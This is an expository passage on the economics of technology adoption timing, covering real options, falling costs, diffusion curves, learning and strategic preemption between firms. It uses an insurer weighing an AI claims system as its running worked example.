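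Mateos-Planas (2000), in *Technology Adoption with Finite Horizons*, studies a firm that can upgrade as often as it likes. Each upgrade costs money in proportion to the quality of the new technology, and the firm loses everything it had learned about the old one. Upgrading often keeps the firm close to the best technology, but the firm pays more often and has less time to learn. A firm that lasts forever upgrades at equal intervals. It also makes its first adoption immediately, because the costs and benefits of the whole plan grow at the same rate g, and when r is above g, starting later reduces the plan's value.

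A firm with a fixed end date, such as one running a public utility on a 20-year concession, generally adopts technologies at uneven intervals. It may even replace some before it has learned to use them properly. Mateos-Planas shows that, under a mild assumption, the firm adopts these after the ones it does learn to use.

Even with repeat adoption, if benefits grew faster than the interest rate forever, their present value would be infinite and a firm could not rank its plans by value. Mateos-Planas rules this out by assuming that r exceeds g. That seems sensible, since an improvement of 20% a year may last for a decade but can hardly last forever. For a firm deciding today, how long the fast improvement will last matters more than whether g exceeds r this year.

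Full upgrade capture also removes the paradox. If the installed system always stays as good as a new one, the firm has no better version to wait for and should adopt when b reaches rK. With partial capture (s below 1), the hurdle still rises without limit as g approaches r if the firm can adopt only once.

### When the cost of switching is lost expertise

In Stephen Parente's 1994 model, which Pavlova extends, a firm can adopt new technology repeatedly and pays nothing for it. Output is again quality times expertise, and the firm loses only expertise when it switches, though the fixed part of that loss is an amount rather than a percentage. The firm chooses both when to improve its technology and by how much.

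Even if the price never falls, switching becomes easier to bear as a firm gains expertise over time. Suppose a technology is 40% better, but adopting it would reduce the firm's expertise by 0.2. A beginner with an expertise of 0.3 would see its output fall from 0.3 to 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, a loss of more than half. A firm with an expertise of 0.8 would see its output rise at once from 0.8 to 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

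Learning also slows as a firm gains expertise in a technology. Expertise grows at the rate λ(1 − h), where h is the current level and λ sets the speed, so a firm with expertise of 0.9 learns only a fifth as fast as one with 0.5. Parente found that the firm should keep its current technology until its expertise reaches a certain threshold, and then switch.

The firm knows in advance how fast it will learn, so it can set all its adoption dates at the start, and they come at regular intervals. Pavlova points out that there is very little evidence for this regularity. The gaps between real firms' bursts of investment vary, which is hard to explain with a model that has no uncertainty.

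### From one firm's date to the S-shaped curve

The falling-cost rule also explains why firms adopt at different times. If K starts at K₀ and falls at the rate d, the rule becomes b = (r + d)K, and a firm with benefit b adopts at

T = [ln((r + d)K₀) − ln b]/d.

With the earlier numbers, the formula becomes T = 5 × ln(60/b). A firm with a benefit of 30 adopts after 3.5 years, and one with a benefit of 60 adopts now. Doubling the benefit brings adoption forward by about 3.5 years, the time K takes to halve.

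Suppose that benefits are lognormally distributed across firms, so many firms have modest benefits and a few have very large ones. Then ln b is normally distributed, and because T is linear in ln b, adoption dates are too. A few firms adopt early, most adopt around the middle and a few adopt late, so the share that has adopted follows an S-curve over time. The curve departs from this shape only at the start, because all firms whose best date has already passed adopt on the first day.

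This works only if the cost falls. Hall and Khan's sketch of the same idea allows a constant cost, but if neither the cost nor the benefits ever changed, every firm that was going to adopt would do so immediately.

Larger firms adopt first if their benefits grow with their size while K does not. David first used this reasoning to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. Farmers with more land under wheat and other small grains bought reapers first. Smaller farms followed when the machine became cheap enough relative to harvest workers' wages, and after McCormick improved the design in 1845. But David warns that the largest firms under one technology will not always be the first to adopt the next, which may save on a different input.

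The formula also shows that the curve is steeper, with adoption dates closer together, if the cost falls quickly or if firms are much alike. If the technology became twice as valuable to every firm, they would all adopt 3.5 years earlier, but the curve would be no steeper. David reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different distribution of firms, and uses it to criticise the earlier practice of treating a steep curve as a sign of high profits.

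Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of 12 industrial innovations is the main evidence on the other side. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey 2020) recounts that the time for half of the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and required a smaller investment relative to the firm's assets. The statistical fit was extremely close, but Mansfield estimated six numbers from 12 innovations, and the size of the effects depended somewhat on one unusual case, tin cans. David suspects that the profitability effect came from the innovations that needed a lot of fixed capital, and that it actually reflected differences in the scale of firms' output.

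A fast-falling price gives buyers a reason to wait, so it does not always bring a wave of purchases. If K reached 100 in the example and then stopped falling, the hurdle would be 10 instead of 30, and many of the remaining firms would adopt at once. Stokey describes a slightly similar case, in which quality-adjusted prices of American tractors fell most sharply before 1920 but few farmers bought tractors until later. Manuelli and Seshadri, whose 2014 study she draws on, explain the timing largely by wages, which rose sharply from the mid-1930s and made saving labour more valuable. On their account, much of the change was therefore in b.

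### Diffusion by word of mouth

Mansfield himself explained the S-shaped curve with the learning or epidemic model, in which firms hear about a technology from those already using it. If P is the share of firms that have adopted, it grows at the rate

nP(1 − P),

where n measures how quickly contact turns into adoption. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to spread the news, and slow at the end because there are few firms left to hear it.

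The table compares this with the falling-cost rule when the median firm has a benefit of 30 and about two-thirds of firms have a benefit between 18 and 50. The word-of-mouth calculation starts with 8% of firms and uses an n of 0.69 a year.

| Year | Cost of adopting | Adopted: falling cost | Adopted: word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 134 | 28% | 27% |
| 4 | 90 | 58% | 59% |
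| 6 | 60 | 84% | 85% |
| 8 | 40 | 97% | 96% |

The two curves would look the same in any industry survey. But a firm that has not adopted by year 4 is missing out on a profit if adoption spreads by word of mouth, whereas it is right to wait under the falling-cost rule. If all the firms in the falling-cost column were shortsighted, about 79% of them would adopt in year 0, so nearly all of the delay in that column comes from firms looking ahead.

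Data on individual firms can test the falling-cost rule better, because the rule predicts which firms adopt first. Karshenas and Stoneman studied the spread of computer-controlled machine tools among British engineering firms. They estimated how a firm's chance of adopting in a given period depended on its characteristics, such as size, on the technology's price and how that price was expected to change, and on how far the technology had already spread. They found strong evidence that firms' characteristics mattered and that firms became more likely to adopt as the tools spread. The second finding fits Mansfield's model, but it does not prove that firms were passing on news. As Karshenas and Stoneman note, a technology's spread can also put pressure on competitors or make its benefits less uncertain for firms still deciding.

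## Waiting when the benefit is uncertain

A firm can set its adoption date in advance if it knows how fast a cost will fall, but not if it doesn't know what the technology will earn, because the best date then depends on information it does not yet have. By waiting, the firm may learn that adopting would have been a mistake.

### A choice between this year and next

Suppose the insurer considers a smaller AI system that handles only car claims. In units of $10,000, changing over costs K = 100, and the system earns 8 in its first year, which for simplicity is received immediately. During that year, a regulator will decide whether an AI system may settle small claims without a person's signature. If the regulator allows it, the benefits after the first year will be worth 180 at the end of that year. If not, they will be worth 60. The two outcomes are equally likely, and r is 10%.

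| Regulator's decision | Adopt now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | −100 + 8 + 180/1.1 = 71.6 | (180 − 100)/1.1 = 72.7 |
| Refuses | −100 + 8 + 60/1.1 = −37.5 | 0 |
| Average | 17.1 | 36.4 |

Adopting now has a net present value of about 17, but waiting is worth about 36. If the regulator agrees, the insurer does about equally well either way. If the regulator refuses, the insurer loses 37 if it has adopted and nothing if it has waited.

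The first-year benefit would have to be about 27, rather than 8, to justify adopting now. About 9 of the 27 is the interest the insurer saves by paying a year later, which it would save even if it knew what the regulator would decide. The other 18 is the expected loss it avoids by waiting, which is a one-in-two chance of losing 40 (by paying 100 for something worth 60), discounted by a year.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) works through a similar case. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100 now and for either $150 or $50 from next year on. If the two later prices are equally likely, building now is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386. The firm should build now only if the chance of the higher price is above 88%.

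Pindyck also asks whether the firm could build at once and protect itself by selling widgets in advance at the expected price of $100. This would steady its income, but the factory would still be worth only $300 on average. Waiting is better because it lets the firm avoid building a factory it doesn't want, which a hedge cannot do.

### The bad news principle

The good outcome of 180 plays no part in the calculation of the 27. The table below changes one outcome at a time.

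| Value if the regulator agrees / refuses | Adopt now | Wait | First-year benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 60 | 17 | 36 | 27 |
| 1,000 / 60 | 390 | 409 | 27 |
| 180 / 40 | 8 | 36 | 36 |

Improving the good outcome adds the same value to adopting now as to waiting, because the insurer gets the system either way. Worsening the bad outcome hurts the insurer only if it has already adopted. Economists call this the bad news principle and credit it to Ben Bernanke. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) showed that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal a mistake times the mistake's expected size. Bernanke notes that this applies even to investors who enjoy risk.

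A project's net present value can therefore be a poor guide to its timing. The insurer should defer the project in the second row, although adopting it now is worth 390. But if a system earned 10 in its first year and was certain to be worth 105 at the end of it, adopting now would be worth only 5.5 and waiting would be worth 4.5. The insurer should adopt this system now, because no later news could make it regret doing so.

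Maoz, in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, instead describes delay as accepting a lower present value of earnings in return for a lower present value of cost. In the first row, the insurer's expected earnings fall from 117 to 82 if it waits, but its expected outlay falls from 100 to 45, because it has only an even chance of paying at all. Maoz also finds that the point at which firms invest can stay the same when the profit process changes only at sufficiently high profits.

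The principle holds the odds fixed. If better prospects also make bad news less likely, they do strengthen the case for adopting now.

Bernanke used the argument to explain why investment across an economy can suddenly stop. In his example, energy exporters form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Firms in an importing country can buy energy-using or energy-saving machines, but cannot convert one kind into the other. Investment can collapse even though investing in machines looks better than leaving resources idle, because a firm that waits may learn which kind it needs. In the version he published in 1983, events with unclear long-run effects create investment cycles by making it more valuable to wait for information.

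### A hurdle for a benefit that keeps changing

In the two-date example, one decision by the regulator resolves all the uncertainty, but in practice the number of claims, wages and suppliers' fees keep changing, so the insurer always has more to learn. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest if the benefit keeps fluctuating, and Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book made the method widely known.

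Let V be the value today of all the benefits the system would bring if the firm adopted now. V grows at an average rate g but moves up and down at random. Its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. We assume that past changes do not help predict future ones, as economists commonly do for share prices.

The firm chooses a hurdle, V*, and adopts when V first reaches it. It then gains V* − K. A higher hurdle means a larger gain, but the firm will probably wait longer for it. To weigh one against the other, the firm needs to know what a dollar is worth today if it will receive that dollar only when V reaches V*. The answer is

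(V/V*)^β,

where β is a number greater than 1. If the firm raises the hurdle by 1%, the dollar loses about β% of its value today.

The value of β comes from the fact that the promise of this dollar pays nothing in the meantime. For it to be worth holding, its value must rise by r a year on average. Growth in V raises it by βg a year. Volatility also raises it, by ½σ²β(β − 1), because the promise gains more from a rise in V than it loses from an equal fall. So β is the positive solution of

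½σ²β(β − 1) + βg = r.

The firm's whole plan is worth (V* − K) × (V/V*)^β today. Adding a dollar to the hurdle increases the first part by a fraction 1/(V* − K) and reduces the second by a fraction β/V*. The best hurdle is where these are equal, which gives

V* = K × β/(β − 1).

The hurdle multiple, β/(β − 1), is the minimum ratio of benefits to cost that justifies adopting now. Pindyck reaches the same result with the methods traders use to price share options. In that derivation, the value of the option must equal the net gain from adopting at the hurdle, and both must rise at the same rate there as V increases.

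For the insurer's full claims system, K is $2 million and r is 10%. Suppose the number of claims is growing, so the system's benefit grows by 2.5% a year on average, whether or not the insurer has adopted it yet. V is then b/(r − g), or b/0.075.

| Volatility | β | Hurdle multiple | Value needed | Yearly benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 1.33 | $2.67 million | $200,000 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.90 | $3.79 million | $285,000 |
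| 30% | 1.73 | 2.37 | $4.74 million | $356,000 |
| 40% | 1.51 | 2.95 | $5.90 million | $442,000 |

The first row, which has no volatility, reproduces the earlier rule under certainty for a firm whose installed system shares in all future growth. The equation for β becomes βg = r, so β is r/g and the multiple is r/(r − g), or 1.33. Since V is b/(r − g), the insurer should adopt when b reaches rK, which is $200,000. For a firm stuck with the version it installed, V would be b/r, and the same multiple would give that firm's higher hurdle.

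In their 1982 draft, McDonald and Siegel state that the ordinary rule, adopting when benefits exceed costs, is correct if the value has no variance. That is true only if the value is not expected to grow. Here growth alone produces the multiple of 1.33, and uncertainty accounts only for the increase above it.

The draft also offers a rule of thumb that the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost if the value has no trend and its variance, σ², equals the interest rate. With an interest rate of 2%, the volatility, σ, needs to be only about 14%.

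### Profitable projects that never start

With a yearly benefit of $300,000, the insurer's system has a V of $4 million, so adopting now gains $2 million. The insurer should adopt now if volatility is 20%, but at 40% it should wait until V reaches $5.9 million, because that plan is worth about $2.17 million under the formula.

Waiting is better in that case, but only by about 8%, and the exact hurdle matters little. The plan would be worth $2.14 million with a hurdle of $5 million and $2.10 million with a hurdle of $8 million. An insurer has no market price to estimate a claims system's volatility from, but a moderate error in the estimate would lower the plan's value only slightly here.

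More importantly, the insurer may never adopt. At 40% volatility, V has about a 23% chance of never reaching $5.9 million. This is possible even though V's average grows, because a few very high paths pull up the average while most paths fall. Hall and Khan describe the firm as choosing between adopting now and deferring, but in this model a firm that correctly defers a profitable system may never adopt it.

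More uncertainty can also raise a firm's value while reducing its investment. Pindyck's example is oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and the companies became less sure about future prices. They paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill later, but spent less on developing the oil.

### Interest rates and vanishing opportunities

The two accounts differ on how interest rates affect the hurdle multiple because they hold different things constant. McDonald and Siegel's draft holds the growth of V constant and finds that a higher interest rate lowers the hurdle, because waiting becomes more costly. Pindyck holds the gap between the interest rate r and the growth rate g constant, so growth rises with the interest rate, and finds that a higher rate raises the hurdle.

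A manager would probably find the required yearly benefit easier to follow than the multiple, because it rises in both cases. Suppose r rises from 10% to 12% at 20% volatility. If g stays at 2.5%, the multiple falls from 1.90 to 1.75, but the yearly benefit the insurer needs rises from $285,000 to $333,000 because future benefits are worth less. If g rises to 4.5%, the insurer needs $316,000.

Some opportunities disappear without warning, as when another firm's invention makes a product worthless before a slow company launches it. McDonald and Siegel show that a yearly chance of such a collapse works like an addition to the interest rate in the equation for β. With a 10% chance each year, the multiple at 40% volatility falls from 2.9 to about 2.0. A steady decline also weakens the case for waiting but may not remove it. McDonald and Siegel find that even a firm that expects V to fall by 25%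 over the next year may do best to wait until the benefits exceed the cost by as much as 20%.

The formula has two limitations when a firm applies it to an AI system. Pindyck points out that V does not follow the assumed pattern if running costs are substantial and the firm can switch the system off when it costs more to run than it earns. He also shows that a firm can derive the correct risk adjustment from financial markets only if some traded asset moves with V, and notes that there may be no such asset for a new product unlike any existing one. In that case the firm can still use the formula but has to choose the discount rate itself.

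### Learning by watching

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm always knows what the system is worth today. But an insurer may be unsure whether a system works at all, and may find out only gradually. Jensen (1982), in *Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability*, modelled a firm in this position. As Hoppe describes it, the technology is either profitable or unprofitable, and the firm starts with some level of confidence that it is profitable. Each period, the firm receives a free signal, favourable or unfavourable, and updates its confidence. It adopts once its confidence passes a threshold.

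Suppose an independent laboratory reviews the claims system every quarter. A good system gets a favourable review 70% of the time, and a poor one 30% of the time. After paying for the changeover, the insurer would gain $600,000 from a good system and lose $600,000 on a poor one.

If the insurer starts with even odds that the system is good, adopting at once is worth nothing on average. Each favourable review multiplies those odds by 70/30, and each unfavourable one divides them by the same number. The insurer's confidence that the system is good therefore depends on how many more favourable reviews than unfavourable ones it has seen. It is 70% when favourable reviews lead by one, 84% when they lead by two and 93% when they lead by three.

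Adopting would be profitable on average at any confidence above 50%. But with interest at 2.5% a quarter, the best plan is to wait until favorable reviews outnumber unfavorable ones by three. At the start, this plan is worth about $232,000. A firm with 84% confidence still gains more by waiting, because it may avoid a $600,000 mistake after seeing the next few reviews, and the delay costs relatively little.

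If the system is good, favourable reviews will eventually lead by three, and the insurer will adopt it. If the system is poor, it still has an 8% chance of reaching that lead by luck. Hoppe reports the same pattern for Jensen's model, in which the firm eventually adopts a profitable technology but may adopt an unprofitable one.

According to Hoppe, a later paper by Jensen found that firms able to gather and evaluate more information learn faster but also set a stricter standard, which tends to delay adoption. If the laboratory published monthly, the insurer would wait for a lead of four, or 97% confidence. It would still adopt a good system sooner, after about 10 months on average instead of 22, because in this example the faster learning outweighs the stricter standard.

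Information often costs money. McCardle (1985), in *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that a firm that must pay to learn about a technology adopts it if its confidence rises above an upper threshold and rejects it if its confidence falls below a lower one. The table shows what happens if the insurer must pay $20,000 for each quarterly review.

| | Free reviews | $20,000 a review |
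|---|---|---|
| Confidence at which it adopts | 93% | 84% |
| Confidence at which it rejects | None | 16% |
| Good systems it never adopts | 0% | 16% |
| Poor systems it adopts | 8% | 16% |

The insurer now adopts or rejects a system on less evidence. It rejects a system once unfavourable reviews outnumber favourable ones by two, because the chance that more reviews would change its mind is no longer worth the fee. As a result, it rejects 16% of good systems. As McCardle concluded, even a manager who makes the best possible decisions will sometimes adopt unprofitable technologies and reject profitable ones.

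A firm that rejects a technology may still adopt it later if it can keep learning about it for free. Hoppe describes a model of Jensen's in which the firm has both a free source of information and a paid one, and the free source prevents it from missing a profitable technology forever. As its confidence in the technology rises, the firm may do best to wait, then buy information, then wait, then buy again, and finally adopt.

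### Better versions that may arrive

A firm may know exactly what today's system is worth but not when a better one will appear. Balcer and Lippman studied this problem in 1984 and, according to Hoppe, found that the announcement of a new discovery can lead a firm to put off buying the current technology.

Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, made both the arrival and the size of improvements uncertain, for a firm that cannot reverse its choice. Hagspiel, Huisman and colleagues (2017), in *Disruptive Innovation in a Declining Market*, use a similar model that has an explicit solution. New versions arrive at random, q times a year on average, and each adds u to the yearly benefit on offer. A firm that has adopted keeps the version it bought. Leaving out any profit that the firm would lose on its old product, it should adopt when

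b = rK + qu/r.

This is the earlier rule for a firm stuck with its version, with qu, the average improvement in a year, in place of gb.

In units of $10,000, the insurer's K is 200 and its benefit is 30 a year. If new versions arrive every two years on average and each adds 3 a year to the benefit, the hurdle is 20 + 15 = 35. The insurer should skip both the current version and the next, which would raise the benefit only to 33, and adopt the one after that. If new versions arrive every four years on average, the hurdle is 27.5 and the insurer should adopt now. It should also adopt now if versions arrive every two years but its upgrade capture is one half, because it then gives up only half of the expected improvement.

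The hurdle depends only on the average pace of improvement, so uncertainty about the date of the next version does not raise it. Uncertainty produces large multiples in McDonald and Siegel's model because the benefit on offer can fall, which never happens here. The insurer may regret missing a better version, but waiting does not protect it from finding that the system is worth less than it thought.

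In this model a release is equally likely in every month, however long ago the last one was, so an insurer that has declined a version has no reason to reconsider it until a newer one appears. Hagspiel and colleagues note that in Balcer and Lippman's model, by contrast, an older version can become worth buying because time has passed without an advance. For example, if the insurer sees two years without a new version and concludes that releases will come less than once every three years, the hurdle falls below 30 and it should buy the system it turned down before.

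Releases may also speed up or slow down. *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes, 2015) finds that when the pace can change, firms often adopt a technology some time after its introduction. It also finds that firms invest sooner when they are more uncertain about when the pace will change, which is the opposite of the standard result.

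According to Hoppe, Farzin and colleagues showed that a firm that can adopt only once should wait for more than a positive net present value. Doraszelski extended this result to firms that can switch technologies a limited number of times. He also separated the arrival of a new technology from its later refinement in *Innovations, improvements, and the optimal adoption of new technologies*. A firm may then skip the first release and wait for the refinements, as American steelmakers may have done with the basic oxygen furnace.

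Other models tie the arrival of better technology to the market. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, in *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthrough*, study a firm that can invest in an existing technology or wait for a breakthrough, which comes when market conditions are favourable enough. A strong market therefore gives the firm a reason to invest but also leads it to expect better technology.

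Waiting is not always the best choice, even when the option to wait has value. *Technology Adoption with Multiple Alternative Designs and the Option to Wait* (Cabral and Dezső, 2006) models a buyer choosing between two proprietary designs that improve unpredictably. In equilibrium, the buyer adopts the leading design as soon as its discounted payoff is positive. A multiple of two or three may therefore not suit every uncertain technology.

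### Uncertainty that gives no reason to wait

Uncertainty justifies delay only if the firm expects to learn something useful soon. Bernanke points out that uncertainty unlikely to shrink in the near future does not affect the decision to invest. If the regulator in the two-date example were many years from deciding, the insurer would know no more next year than it does now. Waiting would then be worth about 18 instead of 36. Adopting now would still be worth 17, and the remaining advantage of waiting would come only from interest.

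Hagspiel and colleagues (2017) find a similar result. When they let the profit from the new product fluctuate after adoption, the size of the fluctuations does not change the hurdle, because the fluctuations begin only once the firm has adopted, so it cannot learn about them beforehand.

Some information comes only from doing the work. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* distinguishes uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials from uncertainty about how much work a project will need. A firm can follow prices while it waits, but the insurer may not discover how badly its old claim files are organised until it starts cleaning them. Pindyck's paper on antitrust notes that a firm that can learn only by investing has a reason to start early. A pilot may let it do so without committing the whole K.

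Waiting also has no option value unless the firm actually makes the decision later. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned managers against calling every uncertain investment an option. They mainly had in mind projects that a firm starts small and intends to drop if they fail. If managers can keep changing a project's goals, they may never have to admit that it has failed, and the firm keeps paying for it.

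The same problem can affect a decision to defer. In the two-date example, waiting is worth 36 only if the insurer reconsiders next year and acts on what it has learned. If it doesn't reconsider, waiting is worth nothing, whereas adopting now is worth 17. The insurer should therefore adopt now if the chance that it will reconsider is below about 47%. If its managers would adopt next year whatever the regulator decided, they would lose almost all of the benefit of waiting. Before deferring, the insurer should settle what it expects to learn, when it will reconsider, and what result would lead it not to adopt.

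## When other firms' choices change the best date

So far the insurer has chosen its date as if it had no competitors. A rival that automates its claims first can cut prices and take customers, so each insurer has a reason to hurry. But an insurer can also learn at no cost by watching a rival's project, which is a reason to wait.

### Two firms that commit to dates

Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) models two identical firms that hear of a cost-cutting technology on the same day. The longer a firm takes to adopt it, the less adoption costs, because the firm can change more of its operations cheaply. Each firm picks a date at the start and keeps to it. Hoppe points out that this is the same as assuming a firm never learns what its rival has done early enough to respond.

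Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers. In units of $10,000, their yearly profits are as follows.

| | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Neither has adopted | 50 each |
| One has adopted | 90 for the adopter, 40 for its rival |
| Both have adopted | 60 each |

K starts at 300 and falls continuously at 20% a year, and r is 10%. The first insurer to adopt (the leader) gains 40 a year, and its rival (the follower) loses 10. When the follower adopts, its annual profit rises from 40 to 60, a gain of only 20.

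Each insurer can apply the rule for a falling cost and adopt when its yearly gain equals 0.3K. The leader adopts when K reaches 133, after about 4.1 years, and the follower adopts when K reaches 67, after about 7.5 years. The leader's profits, net of K, are worth 536 today and the follower's are worth 496. If neither ever adopted, each insurer's profits would be worth 500.

The two insurers are identical, yet they adopt more than three years apart. Reinganum's *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981) extends the result to any number of firms. If each adoption makes the technology less valuable to the remaining firms, firms adopt one after another, even as their number approaches infinity. A technology can therefore spread gradually even when firms are the same size and learn about it at the same time.

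### Two firms that can react

Insurers can usually see what their rivals are doing, so they would not keep to the committed dates. If one insurer plans to adopt after 4.1 years, the other can adopt slightly earlier and collect almost 536 instead of 496. The first insurer would then do better to move earlier still. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows where this race ends.

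| Leader adopts after | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 459 | 463 |
| 0.11 years | 464 | 464 |
| 1 year | 498 | 472 |
| 2 years | 521 | 481 |
| 3 years | 533 | 489 |
| 4.1 years | 536 | 496 |

It ends at about 0.11 years, or six weeks, when leading and following are worth the same. Before then, an insurer would rather let its rival go first. The follower still waits until year 7.5, because its gain of 20 a year doesn't depend on when the leader adopted.

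Pre-emption means adopting earlier than a firm otherwise would in order to get ahead of a rival. In this example, it leaves each insurer with 464, less than the 500 it would have had if the technology did not exist. The leader pays 293 for a changeover that would have cost 133 four years later. The table includes only profits, so it leaves out any gain to customers, who could get lower prices four years sooner.

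The insurers would do better to adopt together after 11 years, which would be worth 522 each. But an insurer that expected its rival to wait that long could adopt alone after 4.1 years and get 536. If a sole adopter earned 80 a year instead of 90, adopting alone would be worth at most 521, and each insurer would wait if it expected the other to wait too. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that late joint adoption is an equilibrium when the gain from pre-empting is small enough. Even then, if each insurer feared that the other would adopt first, one would adopt after about 1.7 years, and both would end with 478.

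The result that leader and follower end up equally well off holds for two firms but not for larger groups. It also requires each firm to know what its rival can do. Hoppe describes a model by Hendricks in which firms are unsure whether their rivals are able to innovate. That uncertainty delays the first adoption and lets the leader keep some of its advantage.

There is little direct evidence of such races. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt, which is consistent with rivalry speeding adoption. But the survivor may also have held back because a town that has lost a newspaper is a poor place to invest. Hoppe also reports that a study of machine tools by Karshenas and Stoneman found little sign that a firm's place in the order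 of adoption mattered.

### Letting someone else go first

Suppose instead that the two insurers work in different regions and do not compete. Each would gain $600,000 from a claims system if it is good and lose $600,000 if it is poor, and both are 70% confident that it is good. Adopting now is worth $240,000 on average to each. But if one insurer adopts now, the other will learn from its results within a year whether the system is good. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × $600,000/1.1, or about $382,000, to the second insurer, because it never buys a poor system.

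Each insurer would like the other to adopt first. If nothing settles who goes first, in equilibrium each adopts with a probability of about 13% a year, which makes the other indifferent between adopting and waiting. On average, three years pass before either buys a system it would have bought at once if it had been alone. Each insurer's position is still worth only $240,000, so the delay offsets the entire value of the free information.

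In this example, some firm eventually adopts. In a 1992 model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, the first adoption also reveals the technology's quality, but there is a chance that nobody ever adopts. In Kapur's 1995 model, one firm's experience gives the others only partial information about quality, so after each adoption the remaining firms revise their beliefs and begin a new waiting contest. Baudry and Civel (2018), in *The Fate of Inventions*, let firms differ and made early users' reports unreliable, because any new system has early problems. Their model produces the S-shaped curve, but if the reports are unreliable enough, diffusion can stop soon after it starts.

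### When a technology is worth more if others use it

With network effects, a firm may wait for others even if it has nothing to learn from them. Suppose the two insurers exchange thousands of claims a year because their customers' cars collide, and a new data format would let software settle these claims. In units of $10,000, each earns 10 a year from this work if both use the old format and 14 if both use the new one. An insurer that switches alone earns 6, and the one left on the old format earns 8.

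If both insurers know these figures, they will switch. Whichever moves first can count on the other to follow, because following is worth 14 and staying behind is worth 8. But suppose each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other would follow. Switching first is then worth 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.2, which is less than the 10 from keeping the current format, so neither switches, even though both would be better off if they both did.

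Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). They found that an industry cannot get stuck this way if firms have identical preferences and complete information, but can if information is incomplete. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they considered users who cannot all switch at once. Those who switch early bear most of the temporary cost of incompatibility, which discourages them from switching. The opposite problem, excess momentum, can also arise because users who switch ignore the effect on those they leave stranded on the old standard.

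A technology can have network effects and also reward whoever adopts first. Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, give the example of a company setting up a website in the 1990s. The company benefited as other firms went online and customers got used to buying there, but the first to arrive could register the best addresses cheaply. The address business.com sold for $150,000 in 1997. In their model, firms adopt together less often than they would if they cooperated, and a firm racing its rival adopts too early. They also found that when network effects are strong, a little uncertainty can make the leader adopt sooner, whereas it normally makes a lone firm wait.

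### When it pays to be first

Moving first is most attractive when the leader can secure something scarce, such as a good web address or a customer who will sign a long contract. It is less attractive when the technology may fail and rivals can learn from the result. Hoppe combined both effects in a model where one adoption shows everyone whether the technology works. The firms race to adopt if success is likely enough; otherwise they wait, and the follower does better. Near the point where firms switch from racing to waiting, a slightly worse technology can make both better off, because it ends a race that was costing them more than they gained from it.

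The best date also depends on whether firms must pay for the technology to improve. In a model by Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, firms launch a product whose quality rises with time. If the improvement is free, they race to enter, because a temporary monopoly is worth more than a better product later. If each firm must pay heavily for research until it enters, the second firm to enter has the advantage. An insurer that relies on its supplier to improve the AI model is closer to the first case, and one building its own model is closer to the second.

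Records of new products show a smaller advantage for pioneers than people once thought. Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and found that later entrants were more successful on average. Earlier studies had looked only at surviving pioneers, leaving out the almost half that failed. Hoppe reads this finding as support for her model. The finding is weaker evidence about internal systems, because a rival can buy and examine a new product but may see very little of how an insurer handles its claims.

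### Losing customers during the changeover

A firm can also lose customers while its staff learn a new system. *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013) shows that a competitor can exploit this period to stop the learning altogether.

In a scaled-up version of their example, two sellers can each serve a customer for $50, and two customers arrive one after the other. One seller is considering a new technology that would make its first job cost $75 and its next $10. Serving both customers would cost $85 with the new technology and $100 with the old one, so adopting would save $15 overall.

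If the adopter wins the first customer, it can charge just under $50 for the second job and make $40, so it would accept as little as $35 for the first. But if the rival wins the first customer, the adopter learns nothing and its cost stays at $75. The rival can then charge almost $75 for the second job and make $25, so it would accept as little as $25 for the first. The rival therefore wins the first job by offering about $35, losing $15 on it and making $25 on the second. The adopter sells nothing, so even a tiny up-front cost deters it from adopting.

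Sellers in this model prefer technologies they can learn quickly, sometimes over others that would save more in total. Waiting leaves a firm fewer customers to learn on, so it adopts immediately or never. This is an exception to Hall and Khan's claim that a firm chooses between adopting now and deferring.

More competition can make adoption easier or harder. If a third seller is exactly as efficient as the rival, neither can profit from blocking the adopter, and the adopter takes up every technology worth having. A much more efficient third seller can be a greater threat to the adopter than the original rival. In the model, everyone knows how fast the adopter will learn. A real competitor would have to guess how long another insurer's AI project will stay in trouble, and might therefore hesitate to sell below cost.

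### Why established firms move late

An established firm has another reason to delay: its new product takes sales from its old one, which economists call cannibalization. In the duopoly example, the leader earned 90 but gave up 50, so it gained only 40 and waited 4.1 years. An entrant earning the same 90 with no existing profit to lose would adopt at once, because that 90 equals 0.3 × 300.

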